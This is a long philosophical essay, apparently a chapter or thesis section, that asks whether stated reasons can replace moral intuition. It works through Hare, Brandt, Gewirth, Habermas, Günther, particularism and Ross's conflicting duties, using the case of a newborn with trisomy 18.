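Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, replied that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition" into his account of moral language. The intuition, which Sidgwick put at the base of utilitarianism, is that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good. Nagel describes it as perfectly respectable, but not everyone shares it. He imagines a libertarian who thinks it would be wrong to tax her to support poor single mothers, and also wrong to tax other people to support her if she were one. She is willing to apply her principle to everybody and understands the word "ought", but she doesn't think that adding up preferences is the way to find out what people ought to do.

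Munzer finds a gap in a nearby step of Hare's argument. Universalisability requires people to make the same judgement about situations that are alike in the relevant respects, so Hare has to say which respects are relevant. According to Munzer, Hare first suggests effects on people's preferences as a candidate, then treats the matter as settled a few pages later. A religious person might instead think that what matters about an act is whether God can accept it, and her judgements could be just as prescriptive and universal as Hare's.

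Hare has a good reply to Munzer. A prescription expresses a preference, so anyone who makes moral judgements is already expressing preferences. Hare also thought that if I fully imagine another person's suffering, including how much she wants it to stop, I will form an equally strong preference that it stop if I were in her place. If I don't, I haven't fully imagined it. Hare says that people who reject his conclusion are free not to make moral judgements, but that if they change the meaning of "ought", they are no longer asking the same question.

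This supports at most the fourth step. Suppose the newborn's physician vividly imagines being the girl, then each of her parents, and forms preferences about what should happen in each position. She still has to combine those preferences. She could add them up, as Hare would, give priority to whoever is worst off, or let the parents decide because it is their child. Nagel says that even a person who was thinking only of herself, and might end up in any of these positions, would not have to choose whatever maximised her expected satisfaction.

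It is also unclear which preferences she should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hare left this partly unfinished, though he was inclined to count them all. That would include the parents' preferences about treatment they will not undergo themselves. Whether these should count as much as the girl's desire to be free of pain is a moral question, and no one can answer it by studying how English speakers use "ought". Nagel's charge therefore seems right. The moral intuition in Hare's theory is that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight and that we should satisfy as many as possible, allowing for their strength.

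Munzer also doubts that people can reliably tell linguistic intuitions from moral ones. Philosophers have long disagreed, for example, about whether words like "cruel" and "rude" have moral views built into their meanings. If they do, someone who consults her sense of what "cruel" means may be consulting her moral views too.

A less ambitious version of the argument may still work. In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal (2019) defends one that does not by itself lead to utilitarianism. B is inconsistent if he says that creditors ought to imprison debtors and then makes an exception for himself. But consistency alone doesn't determine whether he should give up the principle or go to prison.

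### Brandt: what fully informed people would support

Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium, arguing that making beliefs coherent does not justify them unless some were credible to begin with. He therefore wanted a starting point outside moral belief. He also thought ordinary moral words were too vague to support the arguments Hare based on them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he gave these words new definitions and tried to work out what followed.

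Brandt defined "good" as "rationally desired", according to the encyclopedia entry *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*. A desire is rational if it would survive or arise from what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which means repeatedly bringing to mind all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Suppose a man craves prizes because his parents ignored him unless he won one. His craving is irrational if it fades once he has repeatedly faced the facts about where it came from and how little the prizes please him, and rational if it persists. Brandt intended the process to use only facts and logic, so no therapist tells the man what he ought to want.

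Brandt then asked which moral code fully rational people would tend to support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. He defined an act as morally wrong if that code would prohibit it. He argued that fully rational people would choose a code that broadly maximises welfare. Insofar as they were benevolent, they would want it to maximise lifetime happiness rather than the satisfaction of desires.

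This partly answers Ronzoni and Valentini's complaint that culture distorts desires as well as intuitions, because a desire that depends on a false belief should fade when the person learns the truth. But not all objectionable desires depend on false beliefs. A landowner might know everything about how his tenants live and still want to keep his privileges.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Brandt's method of justification, makes a related criticism of *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. It argues that people choose Brandt's utilitarian code mainly because they are already benevolent, and much less because of cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt conceded that cognitive psychotherapy might fail to make a selfish person benevolent.

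A selfish adult choosing a code for the rest of her life knows she will never be a newborn with trisomy 18. She might one day be the parent of one, and she will probably pay taxes or insurance premiums towards the care of others. She could reasonably prefer a code that lets parents decide everything and gives the baby no claims of her own. A benevolent adult with the same information would want the code to take account of the baby's suffering. If Brandt favours the benevolent adult's choice because benevolence is a virtue, he is relying on a moral judgement.

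Brandt's best reply is that he can use benevolence in his argument as a fact about human beings, without calling it a virtue. Most people care about others to some extent, and psychologists can investigate whether this concern would survive exposure to the facts. Selfish people also have reasons to compromise, since a code protects them only if other people are willing to support it. But on this view the right code depends on how benevolent people happen to be, and if fully informed people were all selfish, Brandt could not say that their code was morally mistaken.

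Brandt's definition of "wrong" faces another difficulty. Suppose that fully informed people would all support a code under which nobody had to relieve the pain of babies who were going to die anyway. We could understand this and still ask whether it is wrong to leave the babies in pain. Brandt can reply that his definition replaces a muddled question with one that we can answer. But no amount of information about people's desires seems to settle whether the new question is as important as the old one.

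Brandt's account of what informed people would support is a psychological prediction, so the charge that it hides a moral intuition doesn't succeed. The charge is much stronger if he also claims that everyone ought to obey the code informed people would support, including those who don't want to. To defend that claim, he would need some view about why informed desires have authority over what people may do to one another.

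### Gewirth: from needing freedom to having a right to it

Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts must accept a moral principle, whatever she wants. He first published the argument in full in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In a passage that Toddington quotes, Gewirth divides it into three stages. First, an agent regards her purposes as good, so she must also regard as good the freedom and well-being she needs to act. Second, she must then claim a right to them. Third, because her reason for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes, she must accept that every other agent has the same right.

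The result is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he offered the principle as a rational justification of universal human rights.

Gewirth argues entirely from the agent's own point of view. He claims only that an agent has to treat freedom as good or else contradict herself, so he doesn't need to assume the kind of objective value that Ronzoni and Valentini consider metaphysically dubious.

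Most of the difficulty is in the second stage. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, argues for it by supposing that an agent denies having the right and deriving a contradiction. In a slightly shortened form, she would have to reason as follows:

1. I must have freedom and well-being.
2. I have no right to them.
3. So it is not the case that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
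4. So they may take them away.
5. So it is permissible for me not to have freedom and well-being.

The fifth statement contradicts the first. Since every agent must accept the first, Gewirth concludes that no agent can consistently accept the second. He calls the right an agent must claim "prudential", because at this point she is thinking only about her own purposes. It becomes a moral right when she extends it to others.

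Martin Golding objected that he could not understand what a prudential right was. Someone who cares only about her own interests can demand that other people leave her alone, but she doesn't need to say that they owe it to her. Golding also denied the contradiction, because he read the "must" in the first statement as describing what she needs and the later "may" as giving moral permission.

Gewirth replied that philosophers have long recognised prudential uses of "ought", as when we say that someone ought to save for her old age. He argued that some rights, such as legal rights, are not moral. He also argued that rights do not depend on agreement, because slaves have claimed a right to freedom against masters who did not recognise one. He answered the charge of contradiction by insisting that "must" and "may" are both prudential and express what the agent requires for her own action.

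Gewirth also had an argument aimed at an amoralist, a person who refuses to use moral words at all. If her life is threatened and she can save herself only by running away, she has to admit that she ought to run. She ought therefore to be free to run. Being free to run means that nobody stops her, so other people ought not to stop her. Since she thinks her needs are the reason they must let her run, Gewirth says that she regards this as owed to her, and so as a right.

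The argument goes wrong when it moves from what she ought to do to what other people ought to do. If two amoralists are drowning near a plank that will hold only one of them, each may think "I must have that plank" without thinking that the other ought to let her have it. Each may expect the other to fight just as hard, and may even think the other would be foolish not to, and neither would be contradicting herself.

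Gewirth could answer that each of them makes a prudential demand on the other. Then "she ought to let me have the plank" means that my purposes require her to let me have it. If I extend this to everybody, I conclude that other people's purposes require me not to interfere with them. I can believe that and still have no reason to leave them alone. For the third stage to work, "ought" must express a reason for other people to act, not just describe what would suit me. But then I have already assumed that one person's needs can create duties for another, which is a moral judgement.

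*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends this part of the theory. On this reading, Gewirth's concept of prudence requires a person to identify with the role of an agent in general, which gives her a reason both to claim the rights and to recognise them in everyone else. If prudence did require that, the move to other people's rights would be much easier. But the drowning amoralists seem prudent while thinking only of their own survival, and someone who has to think of herself as one agent among others has already gone a long way towards impartiality.

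Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's claim. He argues that even if only the first stage of Gewirth's argument is sound, anyone who believes that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must still interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle. This could be useful to lawyers and governments that already accept human rights, but it doesn't help to replace moral intuition, because the belief in equal dignity is a moral premise that still needs justifying.

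Even if the argument succeeded, it would do little to protect the newborn girl, who is not yet an agent and may never become one in Gewirth's sense. He held that people who lack the abilities of agency have these rights only in proportion to the abilities they have. He thought, for example, that the rights of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, were much reduced. A physician who believes that a baby's pain matters as much as an adult's will need a different argument.

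### Habermas: the presuppositions of argument

Habermas started from people who are trying to convince each other. He thought Gewirth and others were wrong to start from a single person and her purposes. In his 1983 essay *Discourse Ethics*, he proposed two principles.

The discourse principle, or D, states that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion about what to do in which only reasons carry weight. The participants test norms with the universalisation principle, or U, which states that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm would probably have for each person's interests. Habermas thought that the people affected should carry out this test together, rather than leave it to a philosopher working alone, as Kant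 or Rawls might, because each person may be wrong about what the others can accept.

To justify U, Habermas argued that anyone who engages in serious argument already accepts certain rules. He listed several, drawing on the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. Participants may make or question any claim and express their attitudes, wishes and needs, and nobody may use force to stop them. Suppose a hospital committee announces, "We convinced ourselves that the visiting rule is fair by keeping the nurses who objected out of the room." This statement undermines itself without being formally contradictory, because people who shut out objections have not found out whether the rule can withstand them. Habermas, following Karl-Otto Apel, called this a performative contradiction. Even a sceptic who argues against the rules has to rely on them to do so.

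Habermas claimed that these rules, together with an understanding of what it is to justify a norm, lead to U. He only sketched the derivation, and it looks incomplete. A committee could follow the rules of discussion, letting the newborn's parents speak and answering every point they made, and still decide that their interests count for less than the surgeons'. To reach U, we also have to assume that a norm must be acceptable in light of each person's interests.

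A better-known objection is that the norms of arguing do not bind us when we are not arguing. While a surgeon is discussing the operation with the parents, she has to let them object. It doesn't follow that she has to respect their wishes once she has left the room, or that she had to discuss it with them at all. The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer distinguished the demands of rationality, which concern arguments regardless of who makes them, from moral duties, which concern people regardless of how good their arguments are.

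Habermas accepted part of this. He agreed that a rule we can't avoid in discussion may not apply outside it, and he criticised philosophers who tried to derive political freedoms directly from the rules of debate. He therefore needed U, a principle people use in discussion to test norms for the rest of life. But one can still ask why a person should act on a norm just because it would pass the test.

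His best reply is that people can't simply opt out of argument. They make requests, promises and accusations all the time, and when somebody challenges these, they have to give reasons or lose the other person's cooperation. Habermas thought that nobody could withdraw from such communication for long without isolating herself and damaging her sense of who she is.

Habermas is probably right about withdrawing completely, but withdrawing selectively is much easier. People in many societies have reasoned carefully with their own group while giving orders to everyone else, without seeming to lose their sense of who they were. To show that they were wrong, he needs the judgement that they owed a justification to everyone their actions affected. He needs it in the newborn's case too, since the girl will never take part in the discussion. Someone has to speak for her, and the rules that speakers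 accept when they argue with one another do not establish that duty.

Ronzoni and Valentini do not direct their charge at Habermas. They set aside theories that rely on real agreement because these mostly let the participants decide which norms to adopt. However, a version of the charge does succeed against his attempt to justify the universalization principle (U). His intuitions about what people do when they argue are not moral ones, and many of them are convincing. But the justification also relies on the moral judgement that everyone affected has a claim to be included and to have their interests considered.

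### Günther: justifying a norm and applying it

Ronzoni and Valentini also object to theories of hypothetical agreement on other grounds. If the conditions of the agreement include moral ideas such as equality, the theorist has assumed them without argument. If the conditions are purely formal, the resulting principles will be too abstract to guide anyone. Their example is Onora O'Neill, who argues that people cannot coherently want everyone to adopt a principle of severely injuring others, because the victims would be unable to act on it. Ronzoni and Valentini reply that we still have to decide what counts as injury. O'Neill leaves this to judgement, and they think her theory therefore still relies on moral intuitions.

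Klaus Günther, a German legal philosopher who worked with Habermas's theory, offered a way to answer this kind of objection in *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988). He separated justifying a norm from deciding whether it is the appropriate norm for a particular case. To justify a norm, people ask whether everyone could accept the effects of following it in the circumstances they can foresee. They can't foresee every circumstance, because that would take unlimited knowledge and time, so even a fully justified norm holds only other things being equal. To apply it, they have to examine all the relevant features of the case and every other norm that might bear on it.

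Justifying a norm impartially means considering everyone's interests, while applying it impartially means considering every relevant feature of the situation. Habermas later adopted this distinction.

In the newborn's case, the physicians and parents might agree that the norms of not killing deliberately, benefiting patients, and respecting parents' reasonable choices are all justified. They could still disagree about whether refusing surgery is a reasonable choice for a child with this heart condition. They could also decide that one norm is inappropriate here without rejecting it for other cases.

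This is a good answer to the complaint that abstract norms are useless or unjustified. It also leaves plenty of room for discursive justification, because a nurse can point out that the others overlooked the pain of repeated procedures, and they can check whether she is right. But someone has to recognise that the pain is relevant and judge how it affects the choice between norms. If the physicians disagree about that, Günther offers no procedure guaranteed to settle it.

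## Can a principle be applied without further judgement?

The physicians in Günther's theory can agree on every norm and still disagree about what to do. A simple picture of moral reasoning makes this look puzzling. On the deductive model, a person reasons from a general principle and a description of the case to a verdict, and anyone who accepts the principle and the description has to accept the verdict too. In the newborn's case, a surgeon might argue:

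1. It is wrong to harm a patient.
2. Withholding surgery would harm this girl.
3. So it is wrong to withhold surgery from her.

The argument is valid, and hardly anyone on the ward would reject "do not harm" as a general rule. The dispute is about whether withholding surgery would harm the patient. The surgeon thinks it would, because the patient will die sooner without the operation. Her parents think operating would harm her, because it would put her through pain for a few more weeks of life. They could use the same principle in an argument of the same form to conclude that operating is wrong.

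Defining "harm" doesn't help much. Even if everyone agrees that harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, they still have to compare an early death with a life that will probably last less than a year, with surgery at the start and severe impairment throughout. The survival figures are relevant, but nobody can tell from them whether those months would be good for her.

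The deductive model works better when every term in the principle is non-moral. A nurse with a clock and a pain scale could apply the principle "Choose whatever leaves the patient with the fewest hours of pain". But the principle would rule out almost anything that prolongs a life with some pain in it, and most people would reject it for that reason. Richardson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks moral theories are always open to challenge from their results in particular cases. He therefore considers it very unlikely that we will ever have a theory from which we can confidently deduce what to do in every case. Someone who accepts the weak form of the replacement claim could keep the principle and accept its results, because she doesn't treat verdicts about particular cases as evidence.

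### Kant's regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave a general argument that judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, cannot consist entirely of following rules.

Suppose the ward has a rule against prolonging suffering pointlessly, and a junior doctor isn't sure whether it applies to another week of artificial nutrition. A consultant gives her a second rule, that suffering is pointless if the patient has no prospect of benefit. She then has to decide whether the girl has such a prospect. A third rule about prospects would leave her with another decision of the same kind. If she needed a new rule every time, she could never apply any of them, so at some point she has to recognise that a rule fits the case without relying on another rule.

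Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it as they learn rules. He wrote that a physician may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still blunder in using them. The physician may lack either natural judgement or enough practice with examples and real cases.

This regress resembles the one in Carroll's story, but it begins earlier. Achilles has all his premises and cannot make the Tortoise draw the conclusion, whereas the junior doctor is still trying to establish a premise.

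Kant's argument is convincing, but it applies to every rule, moral or not. It also doesn't show that the junior doctor has no reasons for her judgement. Discursive justification doesn't require a rule for every step. The doctor might say that the girl has begun to settle when her mother holds her, and her colleagues could go and look.

### McDowell and "add 2"

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about rules that seem to need no judgement. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil writes the series correctly as far as 1000, but then continues 1004, 1008, and believes he is still doing the same thing. Everything he did before, including saying "I'm adding 2 each time", was compatible with continuing this way. A teacher could give further instructions, but the pupil might take those in an unexpected way too.

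McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses this example to defend a view of moral knowledge that he finds in Aristotle. He thinks we are right to be confident that ordinary pupils will write 1002, but that our confidence depends on people sharing interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, not on a mental mechanism that produces the correct numbers. If even arithmetic depends on these shared responses, McDowell argues, it is a prejudice to suppose that a moral judgement is rational only if it follows from a universal principle that someone could write down.

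McDowell believes that a virtuous person's outlook is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules states all the conditions under which acts are right or wrong. He says that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

The virtuous person instead has an ability to see which facts matter most. Suppose she is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and needs comforting. She could attend to the pleasure of the party, but she sees her friend's trouble as the fact to act on. McDowell denies both that she could have ranked all such concerns in advance and that she must be weighing them against each other. On his view, a brave person may not see danger as any reason to run away on a particular occasion, so there is nothing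 for her courage to outweigh.

Wittgenstein's example can't establish uncodifiability by itself. "Add 2" codifies the series, and McDowell accepts that we can deduce each number from it. The example at most removes an objection to his view. To support the view, he claims that any moral code would sometimes give results that strike us as wrong, which is an appeal to intuitions about cases. A philosopher who distrusts those intuitions can answer that in those cases the code is right and our reaction is mistaken. So uncodifiability is a poor argument for relying on intuition, because people have little reason to believe it unless they already rely on intuition.

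McDowell thinks argument can continue where rules run out. In a hard case, a person's reasons may end in "But don't you see?" She can still describe the case more skilfully, or remind the other person what the disputed concept is for. McDowell regards these as appeals to reason, though they fall short of proof. A nurse who thinks more surgery would be cruel could describe the girl's day on the unit, procedure by procedure, and the surgeon might come to agree. This is discursive justification, because he can check the description and follow how it bears on her conclusion. But if he accepts every detail and still doesn't think surgery would be cruel, she has no rule that would prove him wrong.

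The comparison with seeing also has limits. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, observes that we challenge a claim such as "She is in the library" by asking "How do you know?", but a moral claim by asking "Why?" He exaggerates in saying that we never ask how someone knows a moral claim, but the contrast helps explain why "I can just see that it's cruel" is so unsatisfying to hear from a colleague. She has said how she knows, when he wanted to know what makes the surgery cruel.

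### Words that describe and evaluate

Words such as "cruel" and "neglect" make it hard to separate describing a case from judging it. Someone who calls an act cruel is partly describing it and normally also condemning it. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words "thick", in contrast with "thin" concepts such as wrongness.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which include kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt, and accidentally leaving a person off a party's guest list, but not causing pain with a spinal tap. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin, whom Väyrynen also quotes, makes a similar point about kindness. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, kind to refuse if her teeth are at risk, and kinder to share it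 after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. The general claim, called shapelessness, is that acts that fall under an evaluative concept form no pattern that we could pick out in purely non-evaluative terms.

If this is right, a person with no grasp of cruelty could study a long list of cruel acts, described without evaluative words, and still be unable to identify the next one. The deductive model would also face a problem. Suppose a physician argues that neglect is wrong and that stopping the newborn's artificial nutrition would be neglect. Neglecting a patient means failing to give her care that one owes her. So anyone who agrees that stopping the nutrition would be neglect has already judged that the team owes the girl this care.

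Not everyone agrees that such words have evaluations built into their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports Väyrynen's view that a word like "lewd" may convey disapproval only because the people who use it usually disapprove. On that view, the physicians could replace the word "neglect" with a neutral list of what they would and would not do for the girl, but they would then need a separate judgement about whether that conduct was wrong.

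### Dancy: reasons that change sides

*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) argues that anyone who thinks description and evaluation are inseparable in thick concepts must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of holism about reasons. Holism, whose best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy, is the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another.

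If a remark would be funny, that is often a reason to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holists say that if the remark would also be offensive, its being funny may be no reason to make it, or even a reason to keep quiet. They call the offensiveness a defeater. An enabler, in their terms, is a condition that lets something count as a reason, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

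In the newborn's case, a holist might say that prolonging a patient's life usually counts in favour of a treatment, but not when the treatment would prolong only pain. A follower of Ross would be more likely to say that prolonging life still counts in the treatment's favour but that the pain outweighs it.

Dancy is a particularist, meaning he denies that moral thought depends on a supply of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as at best "crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require". But holism alone does not imply this, because a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts. For example, the principle "Return what you borrow to whoever lent it, unless the lender stole it" gives the right answer in both of the borrowed-book cases. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour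 of an act only when the act and the happiness are consistent with the moral law. That would make him a holist about happiness, even though he was strongly committed to principles.

Dancy replied that if reasons vary with context, it would be a "cosmic accident" if principles captured the variation. But that surely depends on why the reasons vary. In the book case, the exception arises because the lender had no right to the book, and a rule about ownership would explain both the normal case and the exception.

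### Could a longer rulebook help?

A particularist therefore needs a reason to think that the list of exceptions could never be complete. Furlan (2024) offers one in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. He argues against principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made popular, which starts from respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Many principlists try to handle exceptions by making their principles more specific. Furlan argues that no finite principle can allow for every exception, because there are potentially infinitely many combinations of non-moral facts and any of them might contain a defeater.

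This argument doesn't work as it stands. The short rule "add 2" determines infinitely many numbers. A moral principle could also apply to infinitely many combinations of facts if most of the differences between them, such as the colour of the curtains on the ward, were morally irrelevant. Furlan needs to show that the *relevant* differences are endless and that nothing unifies them. He thinks the number of circumstances in which reasons change is probably infinite, but a finite rule might still explain all these changes.

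Furlan's practical objections are stronger. He compares a fully detailed set of principles to the American tax code, which he says has 70,000 pages. The rules would conflict, people would need further rules to resolve the conflicts, and the code would lose the simplicity that makes principles easy to teach. He also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought human language always leaves rules somewhat "open-textured", so that people need discretion to apply them.

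These are good reasons for a hospital not to try to write everything down. They don't show that a doctor who uses discretion is relying on intuition, since she may be able to explain afterwards why she made an exception.

Furlan would rather people cultivated practical wisdom and sensitivity to particular cases. That seems sensible, but trained sensitivity can be out of date. Richardson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that moral perception is an unreliable guide to new questions, such as whether society should enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts. A neonatologist who trained when hospitals rarely operated on children with trisomy 18 might see surgery as pointless. The newer survival figures would give her a reason to distrust that perception.

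### Learnable patterns and default principles

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, is one of the main replies to uncodifiability. It begins with how descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our original judgement.

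Their argument, parts of which Furlan quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply those words to new cases.
3. They could not do this unless the acts to which a word applies had something in common that people can pick up.
4. So there is a pattern connecting the non-moral features of acts with their being right or wrong.

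Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if there were no pattern among right acts, there would be no real difference between calling an act right and calling it wrong. Wittgenstein had used the word "game" to show that the things a word applies to may have no single feature in common. They reply that people can recognise new games, which shows that there is a pattern even if it is hard to state. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) describes their related objection that shapelessness, the view that there is no such pattern, conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are.

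Furlan answers that there can be a pattern without an exact code. Nearly all crows are black, but the next one may not be. This comparison is weak because someone who knows only that most crows are black can't tell which crow will be an exception, whereas people with good moral judgement are supposed to recognise exceptions. Furlan's comparison with art is better. Critics can point to a painting's symmetry or clarity to explain why it is beautiful, though nobody has a recipe for beautiful paintings.

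McDowell had already questioned how a hidden formula would explain learning. A pupil hears what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and can then handle new cases. If we suppose he guessed a universal formula that nobody had told him, his success becomes harder to explain.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith make it difficult to believe that moral judgements follow no pattern at all. But discursive justification needs a pattern that people can state. People can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. If moral competence is like this, there may be a complete moral rule that nobody can state, so a physician couldn't offer it to her colleagues.

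She may be able to offer a principle that holds only by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions. Conditions might not be normal because a murderer at the door wants to know where your friend is, or merely because you are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. Richard Holton suggests adding "and that's it" to the principle: if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The added words mean that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes the one about lying.

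Furlan objects that clauses about normal conditions are too vague to guide anyone, and that no clear set of normal conditions exists. He is right that "lying is wrong unless conditions are abnormal" won't by itself help someone who doesn't know whether her situation is normal. But a default principle is still useful in an argument, because whoever wants to make an exception has to explain why. If prolonging life is good by default, the newborn's parents have to explain to the surgeon why prolonging her life would not be good for her. They can say that she would spend most of her extra weeks in pain, and he can check whether that is likely, but he can't look up whether that much pain makes her case an exception.

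### Does applying "chair" take intuition too?

People also apply non-moral words without a complete rule. Suppose two campers find a log with a notch cut into it that supports the sitter's back. They may have to think about whether it is a chair, and they probably can't define "chair" well enough to deduce the answer. We wouldn't conclude from this that they need a special intuition about chairs.

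Väyrynen uses this kind of comparison against philosophers who draw large conclusions about ethics from shapelessness. Words such as "horse" and "red" are also notoriously hard to define in independent terms, and "painful" may be impossible to explain to someone with no grasp of pain, yet none of these words is evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares the failure to find moral principles with the failure to find agreed definitions of truth and knowledge. And if Wittgenstein's argument supports particularism, it seems to support it wherever people apply concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a general result would hardly threaten traditional moral theories, since it would leave Kant's categorical imperative no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

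This is a strong objection to inferring "we need moral intuition" directly from "no rule settles it". The lack of a rule shows only that people need some competence beyond following rules. Whether that competence must be moral depends on what they are judging.

The judgement needed to apply a principle is often not a moral intuition. An experienced nurse may recognise from a newborn's face that the baby is in pain, without being able to list the signs. Her colleagues can find out how often she is right by comparing her judgements with babies' heart rates and responses to pain relief. She may not have inferred that the baby is in pain, but her judgement is about a non-moral fact, so it is not a moral intuition. Someone who thinks discursive justification can replace moral intuition can therefore accept it as evidence.

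Understanding a word may also be enough to apply it in a clear case, even when the word is evaluative. If parents leave a healthy baby alone and unfed for two days while they go on holiday, they have neglected her. If someone knew all this and denied that it was neglect, we would wonder whether he understood the word.

People who understand the word "neglect" may still disagree about whether stopping artificial nutrition would be neglect in the case of the girl with trisomy 18. This case differs from the "chair" case because the disagreement is not only about what to call something. Campers who disagree about the log will have nothing left to argue about if they agree not to call it a chair or anything else, but the physicians will still disagree about whether to feed the girl even if they agree never to use the word "neglect" again. Simon Blackburn writes, in a passage that Väyrynen quotes,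 that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused", and good people can also disagree without being confused about what their words mean.

The physicians can go on giving reasons. One may say that feeding the girl would only prolong her pain, so the team doesn't owe it to her. The other physicians can check the claim about pain, but they also have to judge whether it releases the team from a duty to feed her. If they infer this from another moral belief, they will need to apply that belief to the girl as well. Otherwise, their judgement is a moral intuition, even if they took a long time to reach it and are expert in using the word "neglect".

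They could avoid this kind of judgement by adopting a principle that describes the case without moral terms, such as the one about minimising hours of pain. Applying it would take only medical skill and arithmetic. But they would then need to justify deciding the matter by hours of pain, and neither medical skill nor arithmetic can do that.

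## Can conflicts between principles be settled by stated reasons?

Most people accept several moral principles, so they can face conflicts that a ward deciding everything by hours of pain would not. In the newborn's case, the duty to benefit the girl may call for surgery, while the duty not to harm her and the duty to respect her parents' reasonable choices may count against it. Even if the physicians and parents agreed on exactly what each duty covers, they would still have to decide which one to follow.

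### Ross on conflicting duties

As Richardson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. D. Ross saw no general rule for comparing the stringency of duties and left such comparisons to practical judgement. Ross's pro tanto duties include keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning favours, helping others and not injuring them. These duties can conflict, as when a man who has promised to meet a friend comes across a serious accident on the way. Ross assumed that, even without such a rule, all well-brought-up people would agree that the man should stop and help.

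Ross's view leaves more room for argument than his critics tend to allow. David McNaughton points out in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross derived many everyday duties from a few basic ones. Ross thought that lying is normally wrong because it injures someone and breaks an unspoken agreement to say what one thinks. The duty not to lie is therefore much weaker when that agreement has lapsed, for example with a habitual liar. So a physician who thinks a duty counts for little in a particular case can sometimes explain why. If the newborn's parents have asked not to hear the survival figures, she can say that keeping quiet deceives nobody and breaks no agreement.

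Ross also held that the other duties have weight apart from how much good an act does. In *The Right and the Good*, he imagines that I can either keep a promise to one person, producing 1,000 units of good for him, or break it and produce 1,001 units for someone to whom I have promised nothing. He denies that the one extra unit makes it my duty to break the promise. McNaughton uses the same idea to explain why we shouldn't kill one person to save another. The life lost roughly cancels out the life saved, so the duty not to injure people settles the matter, and we needn't assume that it outranks the duty to help.

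Some of Ross's remarks suggest that he ranked duties loosely. He wrote that helping people comes before keeping a promise only when the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". If he meant trivial compared with other promises, no amount of good could justify breaking a really solemn one. McNaughton doesn't find this view attractive for promises, but he thinks there is a case for applying it to very serious harms, such as killing an innocent child.

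A physician who follows Ross can therefore argue about which duties apply to the newborn, why one of them counts for less than usual, and whether the benefits of surgery exceed its harms. If they do, she still has to judge whether the difference is large enough, and Ross gives her no rule for that.

### Ranking the principles

John Rawls called this the priority problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that a theory with several principles but no way of ordering them is only "half a conception" of justice. He thought that if two people weigh the principles differently and neither can say why, they can no longer discuss the matter rationally. He hoped to reduce our dependence on intuition but admitted he could not eliminate it.

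Rawls's solution was to rank principles in lexical order, so that a lower principle matters only once a society has fully satisfied the higher one. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Rawls put equal basic liberties above his principle about economic inequality, so a society that met his conditions could not trade away its citizens' liberties to make them richer.

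Several writers on medical ethics have proposed their own rankings of principles. According to Furlan, Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above doing good, and Robert Veatch put principles that don't concern consequences above those that do. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser proposed only a partial ranking, which gave priority to avoiding harm.

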